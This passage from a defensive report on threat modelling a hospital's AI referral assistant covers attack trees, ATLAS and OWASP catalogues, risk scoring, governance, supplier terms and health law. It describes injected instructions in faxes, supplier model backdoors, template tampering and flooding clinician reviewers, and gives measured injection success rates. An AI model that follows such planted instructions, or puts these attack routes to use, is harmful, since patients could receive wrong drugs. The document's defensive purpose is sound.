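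Four experts agreed that the threats were relevant, but they asked for impact ratings and more attention to insiders. Their agreement is weak evidence because they came from the researchers' own professional networks. The study also does not score the threats or cover controls.

The biggest limitation of Jaal and Bahsi's work for the invented hospital is the choice of system. They assume that the hospital builds its own model, and Jaal's earlier thesis excludes chatbots. Jaal also argues in the thesis that AI-specific attacks need a conventional attack first, such as a break-in to reach the training data. This doesn't hold for the referral assistant, because an attacker can reach it by sending a fax, which is normal use. STRIDE also has no obvious category for the risk that a clinician trusts a plausible draft too much.

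### An attack tree for a wrong drug

STRIDE produces a broad list of threats, whereas an attack tree covers one bad outcome in depth. Bruce Schneier described attack trees in 1999. The root is the attacker's goal, and the branches are the ways to reach it. At some nodes any one branch is enough, while at others the attacker needs all of them.

For the referral assistant, the goal is that a wrong drug enters the signed summary. Both main branches have to succeed:

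- The draft contains a wrong drug. Any one of these is enough:
  - Someone faxes a forged letter that lists the drug.
  - Someone alters a genuine letter before the practice sends it.
  - Instructions in the fax make the model add or replace a drug. They must survive the conversion from image to text, and the model must follow them.
  - Someone changes the medication list in the EHR, and the assistant retrieves it.
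  - The fax carries false identifying details, and the assistant retrieves another patient's medication list.
  - The supplier's model contains a backdoor, and the fax contains its trigger.
- The clinician signs the draft without noticing.

The clinician's review is a natural place for a control because it lies on every path, but it cannot catch a forged or altered letter, since the clinician checks the draft against the fax and the two agree. Only an independent source, such as the patient, a pharmacy record or a call to the practice, can expose the false drug. Forging the letter is also one of the easiest attacks on the tree because it takes no knowledge of AI.

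An attack tree covers only deliberate acts. Character-recognition software can misread one drug name as another and cause the same harm as an attack, so the hospital should add a branch for accidents. Otherwise, an investigator who uses the tree after an incident may look only for a culprit. Drawing trees takes time, so most hospitals will want to reserve them for the few outcomes they fear most.

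### Catalogues of known attacks

Catalogues of attacks help a team think of threats it would otherwise miss. The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) groups techniques for attacking AI under 16 tactics, which are attackers' aims such as getting in, keeping access or stealing data. One entry describes flooding an AI agent's human reviewers with trivial items, which suggests that junk faxes could tire clinicians at the invented hospital as well as slow the software. Another entry, new in that release, concerns the template that assembles a model's input, which a supplier may ship in the same file as the model. An attacker who alters the template can change the model's behaviour without changing the model itself.

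MITRE also labels each technique "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized" (used in real attacks). Direct prompt injection is "realized" and indirect injection is "demonstrated", while reconstructing training data from a model's answers is only "feasible". The labels give a rough idea of likelihood, but they aren't specific to hospitals. For example, evasion is "realized", but the entry covers tricking malware filters and using deepfakes to pass identity checks, so it provides little evidence about attacks on AI that reads X-rays.

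The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks risks instead of cataloguing techniques. Its 2026 list for language models begins with prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency (giving an AI system more tools, permissions or independence than it needs). According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the other seven are supply-chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in retrieval databases, and improper handling of outputs.

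OWASP (2025) has a separate list for AI agents, which focuses more on what happens after an attacker has fooled the model. Kearns used both lists and found that they describe the same attack differently. Planting false text in an agent's reference collection is prompt injection on the first list and "memory and context poisoning" on the second. The agent list also includes the exploitation of people's trust in an agent, which fills a gap in STRIDE. Neither list helps much with an X-ray model or an unpatched fax server.

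OWASP's numbering changes between editions. Excessive agency was sixth in 2025 and is now third, where supply-chain risk used to be. A threat model that refers only to "LLM03" will therefore confuse anyone who has the other edition, so it should give each entry's name and edition year.

### The health sector's template

A hospital can use the one-page threat model template in the Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide instead of designing its own. It has fields for the system's name, supplier, version, risk tier and data types, followed by its inputs, processing, outputs and outside dependencies. A table then lists eight threats, each with a healthcare scenario and spaces for likelihood, impact, controls and residual risk (the risk that remains once the controls are in place). The last line is for recording who approved the threat model and when.

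The template also gives ATLAS identifiers for five of the eight threats. Compared with the July 2026 catalogue, some of them need correcting. (The full identifiers begin with "AML".)

| Threat in the template | Identifier in the template | Closest entry in ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Training data poisoning | T0020 | T0020, Training Data Poisoning |
| Evasion | T0015 | T0015, Evade AI Model |
| Model inversion | T0024 | T0024.001, Invert AI Model |
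| Direct prompt injection | None | T0051.000, Direct |
| Indirect prompt injection | None | T0051.001, Indirect |
| Model extraction | T0044 | T0024.002, Extract AI Model |
| Supply-chain compromise | T0010 | T0010, AI Supply Chain Compromise |
| Excessive agency | None | No exact match; T0053, AI Agent Tool Invocation, is related |

The missing entries for prompt injection are an oversight, since MITRE added them in October 2023, more than two years before the guide came out. The guide also cites the wrong entry for model extraction. T0044 describes an attacker who already has full access to the model's internal workings, whereas extraction works through queries alone. A hospital that relied on T0044 might focus on protecting model files, which it doesn't have if it rents the model, when it should be limiting queries.

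The template has no column for the attacker or their starting access, no place for trust boundaries, and no row for a stolen staff account or a flood of requests. Its single column for controls also makes it hard to see whether a hospital could detect an attack it had failed to prevent. The invented hospital keeps the template's format and adds these items.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's minimum controls for AI agents include a formal threat model only for the critical tier, which covers clinical agents that directly affect patients. The referral assistant might fall one tier lower because it can't act without a clinician. It still warrants a threat model because it reads text from strangers and has access to patient records.

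### Scoring the eight threats

The invented hospital scores each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores. A likelihood of 1 means a successful attack about once in 30 years, 2 means once in ten years, 3 means once in three years, 4 means once a year, and 5 means three times a year or more. An impact of 1 means a brief inconvenience, and 2 means extra cost or work. An impact of 3 means delayed care or the exposure of a few patients' details, 4 means serious harm to one patient or the exposure of hundreds of records, and 5 means a death, harm to many patients or the exposure of most records.

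The scores below are illustrative. The "before" scores are for a hospital where a clinician signs each summary but there are no other controls. The "after" scores are for the same hospital with the five technical controls added: access control, an API gateway, anomaly detection, isolated execution environments and audit logging.

| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Someone misuses a staff account to read records through the assistant | 4 × 4 = 16 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
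| An intruder steals the assistant's key | 3 × 5 = 15 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Instructions in a fax change a summary or proposed order | 3 × 4 = 12 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| A forged letter puts false facts in a summary | 3 × 4 = 12 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| The supplier's model contains a backdoor | 2 × 5 = 10 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| A flood of faxes delays referrals | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Nobody can trace the source of a false entry | 3 × 3 = 9 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
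| A fax makes the assistant reveal another patient's details | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × 3 = 3 |

Stolen access ranks highest at first, but the controls reduce it sharply, leaving the two fax threats at the top. Results from Kearns support this pattern. Kearns compared the original report-writing application with a safer redesign, using five models that included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. Among other changes, the redesign gave each agent only the data and tools it needed. Attacks with goals outside the report, such as disclosing data or misusing tools, fell from 21.7% to 2.5%, while attempts to change the diagnosis fell only from 58.8% to 40.0%.

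A drop of that size is too small to justify a lower score, because each point of likelihood represents roughly a threefold change. Restricting an agent's access limits what a manipulated model can reach, but the model still has to read the fax and write the summary. The study tested the redesign as a whole, so it can't show how many points a particular control takes off the score.

### The objection that likelihood scores are guesses

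Critics of this kind of scoring can point out that nobody knows how often people attack clinical AI, so a likelihood of 3 is a guess. Multiplying it by an impact score makes it look like a measurement. Multiplication can also give the same score of 10 to a minor problem that happens several times a year (5 × 2) and a disaster that happens once a decade (2 × 5).

The same difficulty affected OWASP (2026), which for the first time compared its experts' rankings with a large body of incident data. According to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 incident records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. It gave the experts' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one-quarter, partly so that data from one unusual year wouldn't outweigh the experts' judgement.

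The expert vote put prompt injection first, although it wouldn't have made the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes the low count to teams working hard to stop injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried. Expert rankings and incident data matched much more closely for disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, so a hospital can be more confident about those risks.

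One reply to the objection is to rank threats by consequence and by the access an attacker needs. Both fax threats belong near the top, whatever their likelihood score, because they could seriously harm a patient and the attacker needs only a fax number. The backdoor could do more damage but requires access to the supplier. This method needs no estimate of how often attacks happen, though it can overrate an easy attack that nobody has a reason to carry out.

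Ranges also make the guesswork less of a problem. Suppose the invented hospital acts on any score of 10 or more. If the likelihood of a stolen key is between 2 and 4, the score before controls is between 10 and 20, so the hospital should act either way. For the backdoor, a likelihood between 1 and 3 gives a score between 5 and 15, which could fall on either side of the threshold, so it is worth questioning the supplier before spending money.

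The hospital can also revise its scores after tests, but a test measures only how often an attack works, and the likelihood of harm also depends on how often someone tries one. The measured success rate can also be imprecise. Kearns ran 20 attacks of each type on each model, and notes that a 20% success rate from so few attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 42%. That range covers more than one point on the hospital's likelihood scale.

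The critics are right that a score of 12 isn't a measurement, but scores are useful for recording what the team believed and why, so that someone can challenge that reasoning later. When ranking threats by consequence and access gives a different order from the scores, a hospital should generally trust that ranking over the scores.

### Residual risk and sign-off

For each threat still above its limit, the hospital can add controls, stop using the feature, share the cost through insurance or a contract, or accept the risk. Both fax threats still score 12, and more technical controls of the same kind probably wouldn't change this. The hospital adds a rule for a short list of dangerous drugs, such as opioids, insulin and blood thinners. If a fax lists one of these drugs and it isn't already in the patient's record, a staff member calls the referring practice, using a number the hospital already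 has on file. The team then lowers its likelihood rating for both threats to 2, which reduces their scores to 8.

The rule takes staff time and doesn't protect against false allergies or diagnoses, so the threat model has to include this in the residual risk. The hospital's governance process determines who may accept that risk. Whoever signs should see the assumptions and the reasons for the scores as well as the final numbers.

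The team reviews the threat model after an incident, a failed test, a new model version, or any change to the assistant's tools or data. It should also repeat its tests after an improvement. In 200 paired trials by Kearns, five attacks succeeded only against the safer redesign. These may be chance results, since each attack ran only once per model and design, but they show why a hospital can't assume that an attack that failed before a redesign will also fail after it.

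### Matching threats to controls

The final table separates controls that prevent an attack from those that detect it or limit the damage. Some entries are clinical procedures, because no technical control can reliably distinguish a forged letter from a genuine one.

| Threat | Prevent | Detect | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misused staff account | Stronger login checks; access based on role | Alerts for unusual record searches; audit logs | Access only to patients in that person's care; rapid account suspension |
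| Stolen assistant key | Short-lived keys in secure storage | Alerts for use from a new location or at unusual volume | Access only to necessary data; isolated environment; rapid key cancellation |
| Instructions in a fax | Clear separation of fax text from instructions; calls about dangerous drugs | Gateway checks for suspicious text; alerts for unusual proposed orders | No power to place orders; clinician's comparison of draft and fax |
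| Forged letter | Calls to the practice about dangerous drugs | Warnings when the fax and the EHR disagree | Confirmation with the patient before prescribing |
| Backdoor in the supplier's model | Supplier checks; approval of each new version | Tests after every update; monitoring of outputs | Isolated environment; return to an earlier version |
| Flood of faxes | Limits on volume per sender | Alerts for unusual volume or cost | Separate queue for known practices; manual processing |
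| Untraceable false entry | Logs of every input, record search, output and signature | Regular checks for gaps in the logs | Protected copy of the logs that the assistant can't change |
| Disclosure of another patient's details | Access only to the record of the patient being referred | Gateway checks for other patients' identifiers | New session for each fax; clinician's review before release |

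## Putting the threat model into hospital governance

The fictional hospital's threat model relies on measures that its security team can't impose alone. Clinic staff have to phone referring practices about dangerous drugs, the supplier has to accept contract terms, and someone must have the authority to postpone the launch. Measures like these become enforceable when a committee or an executive must consider the threat model before the hospital spends money, connects patient data or runs a new version.

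The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide sets out a scheme for putting the threat model into hospital governance, with roles, forms and a model committee charter. The scheme is voluntary. The Council labels its baseline requirements "must", but leaves each hospital to turn them into enforceable internal rules. The American Hospital Association published an endorsement by its cybersecurity adviser, who called the guide a must-read for all healthcare organisations. That suggests the scheme is acceptable to hospitals, but there is no data on whether those that follow it suffer fewer attacks. The guide's three lead authors came from a hospital system, Google and Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals.

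### Committees, roles and the board

The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends using existing committees where possible. Under its recommendations, a hospital with fewer than 200 beds gives responsibility for AI to its quality, patient safety or compliance committee, and an existing leader coordinates the work part-time. A hospital with 200 to 500 beds sets up a standing AI subcommittee, which passes decisions on high-risk and critical systems to its parent committee or to executives. A hospital with more than 500 beds has a dedicated AI committee that reports to the board, with working groups for clinical, security, ethics and supplier reviews.

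The hypothetical hospital has 400 beds, so it needs a subcommittee. The hospital places the subcommittee under its quality and patient safety committee instead of IT governance, because the worst outcomes in the threat model are clinical.

Three leaders hold most of the individual responsibility. The chief information security officer (CISO) is responsible for the risk tier, the supplier checks and the threat model. The chief medical officer is responsible for clinical validation, and the privacy officer for assessing how the system uses patient data. The committee is responsible for the decision to go live, so the people who write the threat model can't approve the system by themselves. The model charter also requires at least one clinical, one security and one privacy member to be present before the committee can make any decision.

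The board receives a quarterly report on the number of AI systems in each tier, incidents and near misses, overdue security fixes, and how many clinical systems depend on the same underlying model. The board also decides how much autonomy AI may have in clinical decisions without the board's specific knowledge. The Council's report template has no dedicated line for risks the committee has accepted or for out-of-date threat models. The invented hospital adds both, because a board could otherwise see a long list of completed fixes and never learn that the two fax threats still score 8 out of 25.

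### From request to retirement

The table shows the gates that the referral assistant must pass. Most come from the HSCC guide and a companion volume, the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026). The invented hospital added the early draft of the threat model.

| Gate | Who decides | Main document | What can stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|
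| Request | Quality committee, advised by the AI subcommittee | Use-case form | A simpler solution without AI |
| Inventory and risk tier | CIO (head of IT) for the inventory; CISO for the tier | Inventory entry and scoring sheet | No named owner |
| Draft threat model | CISO | One-page threat model | A serious threat that nobody can control |
| Purchase | General counsel, advised by the CISO | Supplier's answers and contract | Refusal of an essential term |
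| Go-live | Quality committee, advised by the AI subcommittee | Full threat model, test results and privacy assessment | A risk above the limit, a failed control or no manual fallback |
| Supplier's update | CIO and CISO; AI subcommittee for major changes | Release notes and new test results | Worse performance or a newly successful attack |
| Change to the instructions | AI programme lead, after clinical review | Old and new wording, with test results | An unreviewed clinical effect |
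| Retirement | CIO and chief medical officer | Retirement plan | No safe replacement for the work |

The manager of the heart clinic submits the request on a form that covers the problem, the intended and prohibited uses, the data involved, and who will check the outputs. Applicants must also consider solutions without AI. The obvious one here is an electronic referral form, which would remove most of the fax threats. The manager explains that many small practices would keep faxing, so the committee lets the project continue. The committee could also have approved only a pilot, rejected the request, or deferred it until it had more information.

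The inventory entry records the assistant's owner, supplier, version and connections. Because the assistant is an agent, the entry also records which tools it can call and how a person can stop it.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide provides five questions for setting the risk tier, each scored from 0 to 3. The invented hospital gives the assistant 2 for patient safety, 2 for influence on clinical decisions, 1 for autonomy, 3 for data sensitivity and 1 for possible bias. The total is 9, the lowest score in the high tier, so one point less would make it medium. But the guide's policy template lists "large-scale PHI" among the criteria for the critical tier, so the same system could plausibly be placed in any of three tiers.

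In its companion guide, the Health Sector Coordinating Council advises using the higher tier when a score and a definition disagree, and letting the riskiest part of a workflow set the tier for the whole. It puts AI-driven triage in the high tier and reserves critical mainly for systems that make decisions almost autonomously. The referral assistant flags urgent cases but can't act on them, so the invented hospital puts it in the high tier. Treating every large volume of PHI as critical would put almost anything connected to the EHR in the top tier, and the tiers would no longer help anyone set priorities.

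Before go-live, the team tests the controls in the threat model and rehearses a day of processing referrals by hand. The assistant can't launch if any threat still scores 10 or more. After launch, some changes call for a new review even though they don't look like software updates. For example, someone might edit the assistant's prompt (its standing instructions) so that it adds drugs from outside letters to the patient's medication list. The model is the same, but a forged letter is now more dangerous. The Health Sector Coordinating Council therefore recommends controlling prompts like any other configuration, with named editors, clinical review and a way to restore the old version.

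A supplier's update gets the same attack tests as the version it replaces. The team also checks the security settings, because updates sometimes reset them to their defaults. For a riskier change, the new version can first run in "shadow mode", where it processes real referrals but clinicians don't use its answers.

When the hospital retires the assistant, it exports the records it has to keep, and the supplier certifies that it has destroyed its copies. The IT team cancels the assistant's keys and service accounts, because a forgotten key would still give access to patient records after staff had stopped monitoring the system. The threat model already shows every connection, so the team can use it as a checklist.

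### Whether the critical tier is too late

The minimum controls for agents in the Health Sector Coordinating Council (HSCC) guide require a formal threat model only for the critical tier, but the guide's table of responsibilities also assigns threat modelling for high-tier systems. The HSCC's companion guide requires threat modelling before any supplier's AI enters production, whatever its tier.

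There is a reasonable case for waiting until the critical tier, because security analysts are scarce and existing measures might catch the same flaws. High-tier agents already get human review of clinical actions, real-time monitoring and a yearly red-team test, in which specialists attack the system as an adversary would.

However, a red team needs to know which routes to test and which harms matter. The tiering is also circular, because the hospital assigns a tier by what a system is supposed to do, while a threat model examines what it can reach. In the report-writing application that Kearns tested, the access rules looked sound until someone traced how the software assembled the model's input. A system like that could stay in a low tier because nobody had done the analysis that would move it up. Waiting until the critical tier to require a threat model therefore seems too late for any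 agent that handles PHI or reads documents from outside. The invented hospital requires a one-page threat model for all such agents.

Threat modelling can also come too late. Both guides place it after the contract is signed, when the hospital has lost much of its bargaining power. If the team only then discovers that it needs the supplier's logs to trace a false entry, the supplier can refuse or charge extra. A draft made before signing needs to cover only the data flows, the trust boundaries and the controls that depend on the supplier.

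### A useful tool with an unresolved flaw

Suppose that two weeks before launch, testers find a hidden instruction that makes the referral assistant leave blood thinners out of its summaries. The supplier promises a fix in four months. The clinicians want to launch anyway, because referrals are piling up and some of the patients waiting have heart disease.

When a useful tool poses a security risk, the Health Sector Coordinating Council puts patient safety first. An unmitigated risk that could compromise patient safety disqualifies the tool. If a risk doesn't directly threaten safety, the committee may accept it in writing, with compensating controls and a deadline for the fix. The CISO, the privacy officer and the senior medical leader can each take an unresolved disagreement to the executives.

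The security team would say that the rule forbids the launch, since a missing blood thinner could lead to a fatal bleed. The clinicians could reply that the risk isn't unmitigated, because someone compares every draft with the fax. Whether the rule allows the launch therefore depends largely on how often a busy reviewer would miss the omission and how much protection counts as mitigation. A very strict reading would ban every language model that reads faxes, because no known control fully prevents prompt injection, while a very loose one would allow a launch with only a warning to staff.

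The rule also doesn't cover patient safety risks that have been reduced but not eliminated. Suppose the hospital adds a program that compares the drugs in the fax with those in the draft and highlights any that are missing. The risk is now smaller, but it still directly threatens patients. It doesn't disqualify the tool, because it is no longer unmitigated, but it isn't one of the non-safety risks that the committee may accept either. In such cases the Council weighs benefits against risks, considering clinical necessity and the available controls.

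That weighing is unavoidable when a tool's benefit is patient safety. If the flaw were in the chest X-ray model, refusing to use it could leave an X-ray showing a collapsed lung near the bottom of the reading queue. The committee would have to compare the flawed tool with the hospital's existing process, which also harms some patients through delays and mistakes.

To avoid arguments during a crisis, the invented hospital defines "mitigated" in advance as a threat score below 10, counting only controls that the hospital has tested. If the missing-drug check passes, the assistant can start in one clinic where a pharmacist already reviews each patient's drugs. The approval expires after four months unless the fix has arrived and passed the same tests. If the check fails, the hospital delays the launch. The assistant also stays off while executives consider any disagreement, a point the Council's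 rule doesn't address.

A hospital should be careful when copying the model charter, because the charter's version of the rule omits the disqualifying step. This is probably an editing mistake, since the numbering jumps from 2 to 4. A committee that adopted the charter word for word would lose its clearest grounds for refusing an unsafe tool.

### What the hospital needs from suppliers

Several controls in the threat model depend on information that only the supplier has. The main requests for this information, and the hospital's options if the supplier refuses, are as follows.

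| Request | Why it matters | If the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| List of model components | Shows which products depend on the same model or company | Accept a summary if it covers the main risks; otherwise limit the product's access |
| Independent test reports, with proof of fixes | Show how the product has withstood attacks | Test it before signing, using invented patients |
| Advance notice of updates, with a right to delay or reverse them | Allows new tests before patients are affected | Test on a fixed schedule; keep the right to switch off and leave |
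| Access to logs | Helps trace a false entry or a leak | Record requests and answers at the hospital's own gateway |

The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends requiring an AI bill of materials, which is a list of a system's components, for high-risk and critical systems. It should name the underlying model and its version, the sources of any data used for further training, the software libraries, the hosting company and the other firms involved. If a weakness appears in one model, the hospital can then find every product that uses that model.

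Contract wording about updates needs care. One sample clause in the Health Sector Coordinating Council (HSCC) guide gives the supplier 30 days to report a material change to the product's components, which would allow it to replace the underlying model and tell the hospital weeks later. A better clause in the council's companion guide requires release notes at least 30 days before an update and lets the hospital test, delay or reject it. The companion guide also advises requiring the hospital's approval before any change to the model's architecture, default security settings or handling of data.

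Even a good clause can't keep an old model running indefinitely, because the supplier may rent the model from another company that can retire it. The contract should therefore require the supplier to give 12 to 18 months' notice before the product ends and to help the hospital move to a replacement. The supplier may not get that much notice itself, so the hospital still needs its manual process.

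The hospital's gateway logs can only partly replace the supplier's logs. They record what the hospital sent and received, but not whether a supplier's employee looked at the data or another customer's session mixed with the hospital's.

A hospital should stop negotiating with a supplier that refuses certain terms. US hospitals need a business associate agreement, a contract required by the health privacy law HIPAA, before most outside companies can handle PHI for them. The Health Sector Coordinating Council reports that some suppliers won't sign a hospital's version. The hospital can negotiate over the supplier's version, but it should not send the supplier any PHI without an agreement. The invented hospital also insists that it can switch the assistant off and that its patients' data not be used to train models without written permission.

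For other terms, the committee can approve the purchase with conditions or limit it to a pilot. A 400-bed hospital may have little influence over a large technology company, so it should decide which terms it can give up before negotiations begin. The draft threat model helps because it shows which terms a control depends on.

### AI that arrives without a purchase

The gates above don't catch a doctor who pastes a referral letter into a public chatbot, or a feature that the EHR supplier switches on overnight.

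*Healthcare firms fail to monitor AI tools* (Geller, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the security company DNSFilter, which concluded that healthcare firms rely on AI systems they don't monitor carefully. Providers recognised some of the risks, including improper use by employees, but weren't doing enough to ensure the tools worked properly. DNSFilter sells internet filtering software, so it benefits when hospitals worry about unmonitored tools. Its report is therefore better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

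The Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests that hospitals look for unapproved AI by checking network traffic for connections to known AI services, searching software inventories for AI components, and comparing their medical devices with the US regulator's list of devices that contain AI. These checks can miss AI used on a personal phone over a mobile network, which bypasses the hospital's connection, and new AI features inside the EHR, which may send data over a connection that the hospital already trusts.

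Blocking public chatbots on the hospital's network could lead some staff to use them on their phones. The Health Sector Coordinating Council acknowledges that people sometimes use unapproved AI to get around rules they consider too restrictive. Hospitals still need a clear ban on putting PHI into unapproved tools, but the ban will probably work better if they offer staff an approved tool that does the same job and answer low-risk requests quickly.

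The board report includes both the number of unapproved systems found and the number of systems awaiting review, so it can help show whether slow approvals are leading staff to use unapproved systems. That may be happening if both numbers rise together. A rise in unapproved systems alone could mean that the security team has started searching more thoroughly.

Features that arrive in updates need a different control. The companion guide's model policy keeps each AI feature disabled until the governance committee has reviewed it and the hospital has completed a use-case form. For example, an EHR update might add a button that summarises incoming letters. The button would do much the same job as the referral assistant, using the same faxes, but without the gateway checks or the calls about dangerous drugs. The invented hospital's IT team therefore reads the release notes for new AI features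 and checks after each update that these features are still off.

This works only if the hospital can turn off new AI features, so it should ask whether it can before buying any major software, even if the product doesn't yet contain AI. If a product gains an AI feature that the hospital can't turn off, the hospital should treat the feature as a new system that has gone live without approval. The CISO can then restrict who uses it while the team prepares a threat model.

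### The burden on small hospitals

A small hospital could reasonably object that it can't do all this. The Health Sector Coordinating Council (HSCC) guide's table of responsibilities contains 44 activities, and the full supplier questionnaire in the companion guide has 69 questions. The HSCC also recommends that a hospital reach level 4 of 5 on its governance scale before deploying a high-risk system. That level involves measured controls, regular monitoring and periodic audits, and by default the weakest of three areas determines the overall score. Many small hospitals would probably have to give up clinical AI if they took this literally.

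Small hospitals are also exempt from having a formal AI committee only until they reach a threshold, which the Council lets them choose. Its examples are five active AI systems or a single high-risk one. It classes sepsis prediction as high-risk, so a 25-bed hospital with one such model would already meet the second example threshold.

Several of the Council's proposals reduce the work for small hospitals, which can combine roles, use a basic set of 15 supplier questions, and rely on recent independent test reports instead of hiring their own testers. The minimum list of controls for these hospitals includes an inventory, a privacy and security review, basic contract terms, staff training and a way to switch the system off. It doesn't include a threat model, and neither do the lists for medium and large hospitals.

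If one person runs IT, security and privacy, two fewer people can challenge a decision under the conflict rule. A small hospital should at least keep the clinical and security roles separate, and might ask someone from a neighbouring hospital to review high-risk systems.

Relying on suppliers also has limits, because a product test report does not cover the hospital's fax line or how carefully its staff check drafts. The HSCC guide assigns threat modelling to the hospital's security and data science teams, while the companion guide's table of responsibilities assigns it to the supplier. It would be sensible for the supplier to provide a threat model of the product and for each hospital to add a page about its own connections, staff and procedures. Hospitals that use the same product could share the supplier's part and compare their additions.

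This would save a lot of repeated work, but someone at each hospital would still have to write the local page and keep it current. A hospital that can't spare anyone for that can reduce its risk by choosing simpler AI, such as a tool that doesn't read outside documents or has no access to the EHR.

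## Legal duties and standards

A hospital can choose not to follow the Health Sector Coordinating Council (HSCC) guide, but it must obey the law. The Council warns that using the guide doesn't guarantee compliance with federal, state or local laws. A threat model can't guarantee compliance either, but it can show a regulator what the hospital knew about a risk, how it responded and why.

Some laws on medical AI apply to the company that makes a product, and others to the hospital that uses it. Several of their start dates changed in 2026, so a compliance plan from a year ago may well be wrong.

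### HIPAA duties already in force

The invented hospital is in the United States, so HIPAA is the main binding law on its patient data. HIPAA's Security Rule covers electronic PHI, which includes a referral once the fax server has saved it. The rule requires, among other things, a risk analysis, access control and audit controls, which record activity in systems that hold PHI for later review.

The threat model contributes most to the risk analysis. A hospital that listed the referral assistant as an ordinary server would probably think of stolen passwords and missing updates but overlook instructions in a fax. The threat model covers that threat, but it can't replace the risk analysis because it leaves out the X-ray model and most of the EHR. For access control, the threat model records what the assistant's key gives access to. For audit controls, the threat of an untraceable false entry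 shows which events the hospital must be able to reconstruct.

The Office for Civil Rights (OCR), the part of the US health department (HHS) that enforces HIPAA, still acts on ransomware cases. In June 2026 it settled an investigation of a ransomware attack on the benefit plans of Spencer Gifts, a retailer (HHS, 2026). Hospitals have to follow the same Security Rule as the health plan in that case.

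The HIPAA changes that HHS finalised in November 2026 apply to the Privacy Rule, which is separate from the Security Rule. Hellman (2026) explains in *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* that they mainly strengthen patients' right to see their own records and make it easier to share information when coordinating care.

The changes could still affect the threat model. More sharing may bring in more outside documents, any of which could contain false or hostile text. But a patient who reads their own record might notice a drug they have never taken, an error that a clinician could not detect by comparing a draft with a forged letter.

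### The delayed update to the Security Rule

HHS proposed much more detailed security requirements in January 2025, but they are not law. Higgins and Hafkey (2026), in *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, list what the proposal would require hospitals to do, including:

- meet new requirements for encryption and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity in addition to a password)
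- keep an inventory of their technology and a map of their network
- update their risk analysis at least once a year
- run a penetration test, a controlled attempt to break in, every year and scan for known weaknesses every six months
- get written confirmation every year that business associates have certain technical safeguards in place.

The proposal would also make every detailed specification in the rule mandatory. The rule now labels some of them "required" and others "addressable", and hospitals have some latitude over the addressable ones.

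HHS had planned to finish its overhaul of the HIPAA Security Rule in May 2026 but now projects July 2027. It also moved the work from the "final rule stage" to "long-term actions", as Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported. The law firm takes the new date as a sign that HHS still intends to finalise changes. However, dates in the government's regulatory agenda are planning estimates (Clark Hill, *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda*, 2026). The existing rule applies in the meantime.

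Some of the proposed measures are worth adopting whatever HHS does. Multi-factor authentication makes a stolen password less useful, and misuse of a staff account was the invented hospital's highest-scoring threat before it added controls. The inventory and network map overlap with work the hospital has already done for the threat model. It could reasonably wait before paying for the whole list, because the final text may differ and Higgins and Hafkey expect that compliance could be expensive. The hospital therefore adopts these three measures now and puts off the proposed yearly audit of compliance with the Security Rule.

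Some of the proposal's wording is also disputed. The proposal would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords that follow "current authoritative source recommendations", without naming a standard or a source. The EHR Association objects to this omission in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026). The association represents companies that sell EHR software, so its members have a stake in the outcome, but the concern is fair because a hospital could follow one respected source and then face an inspector who prefers another.

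Open wording does have an advantage, because a rule that named one encryption standard could keep hospitals using it after it had become weak. ASPR warns that quantum computers may be able to break today's encryption. If HHS keeps the wording, a hospital can partly protect itself by recording in the threat model which source it followed and when.

### What US device law requires of makers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets binding cybersecurity requirements for device makers. FDA guidance for makers of AI-enabled devices explains what the agency expects but is not legally binding.

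These requirements don't transfer to a hospital when it buys the device, but the Health Sector Coordinating Council describes the security of AI tools as a responsibility that healthcare providers share with suppliers, including device makers. The maker of the chest X-ray model has to secure the product, while the hospital has to protect the picture archive, its own API key and the route that images take. Someone who swaps two patients' images inside the hospital's network can cause harm even if the maker has met every requirement.

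It is less clear whether the referral assistant is a medical device. It summarises faxes, which looks like paperwork, but it also flags urgent cases, which is closer to clinical judgement. Before signing a contract, the hospital should ask the supplier to state in writing whether it considers the product a device. If it doesn't, it may never have prepared security evidence for the FDA, and the hospital will have to get that evidence through the contract.

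### The EU AI Act

A similar hospital in the European Union would also have to follow the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk. The Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems, from deployers, which use them. A hospital that rents both of its models is a deployer.

The Act imposes extensive duties for systems it classes as high-risk. This classification is separate from a hospital's own risk tiers, so putting the referral assistant in the hospital's high tier doesn't make it high-risk under the Act.

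The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is in force and has postponed them. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in regulated products, which Morgan Lewis (2026) confirms include medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The X-ray model would almost certainly follow the later date. The assistant could come under either date or fall outside the high-risk class, depending on its intended purpose.

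Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The page lists attacks such as data and model poisoning, adversarial examples (the altered inputs used in evasion) and breaches of confidentiality. The duty falls mainly on the provider, because it concerns how a system is designed and developed.

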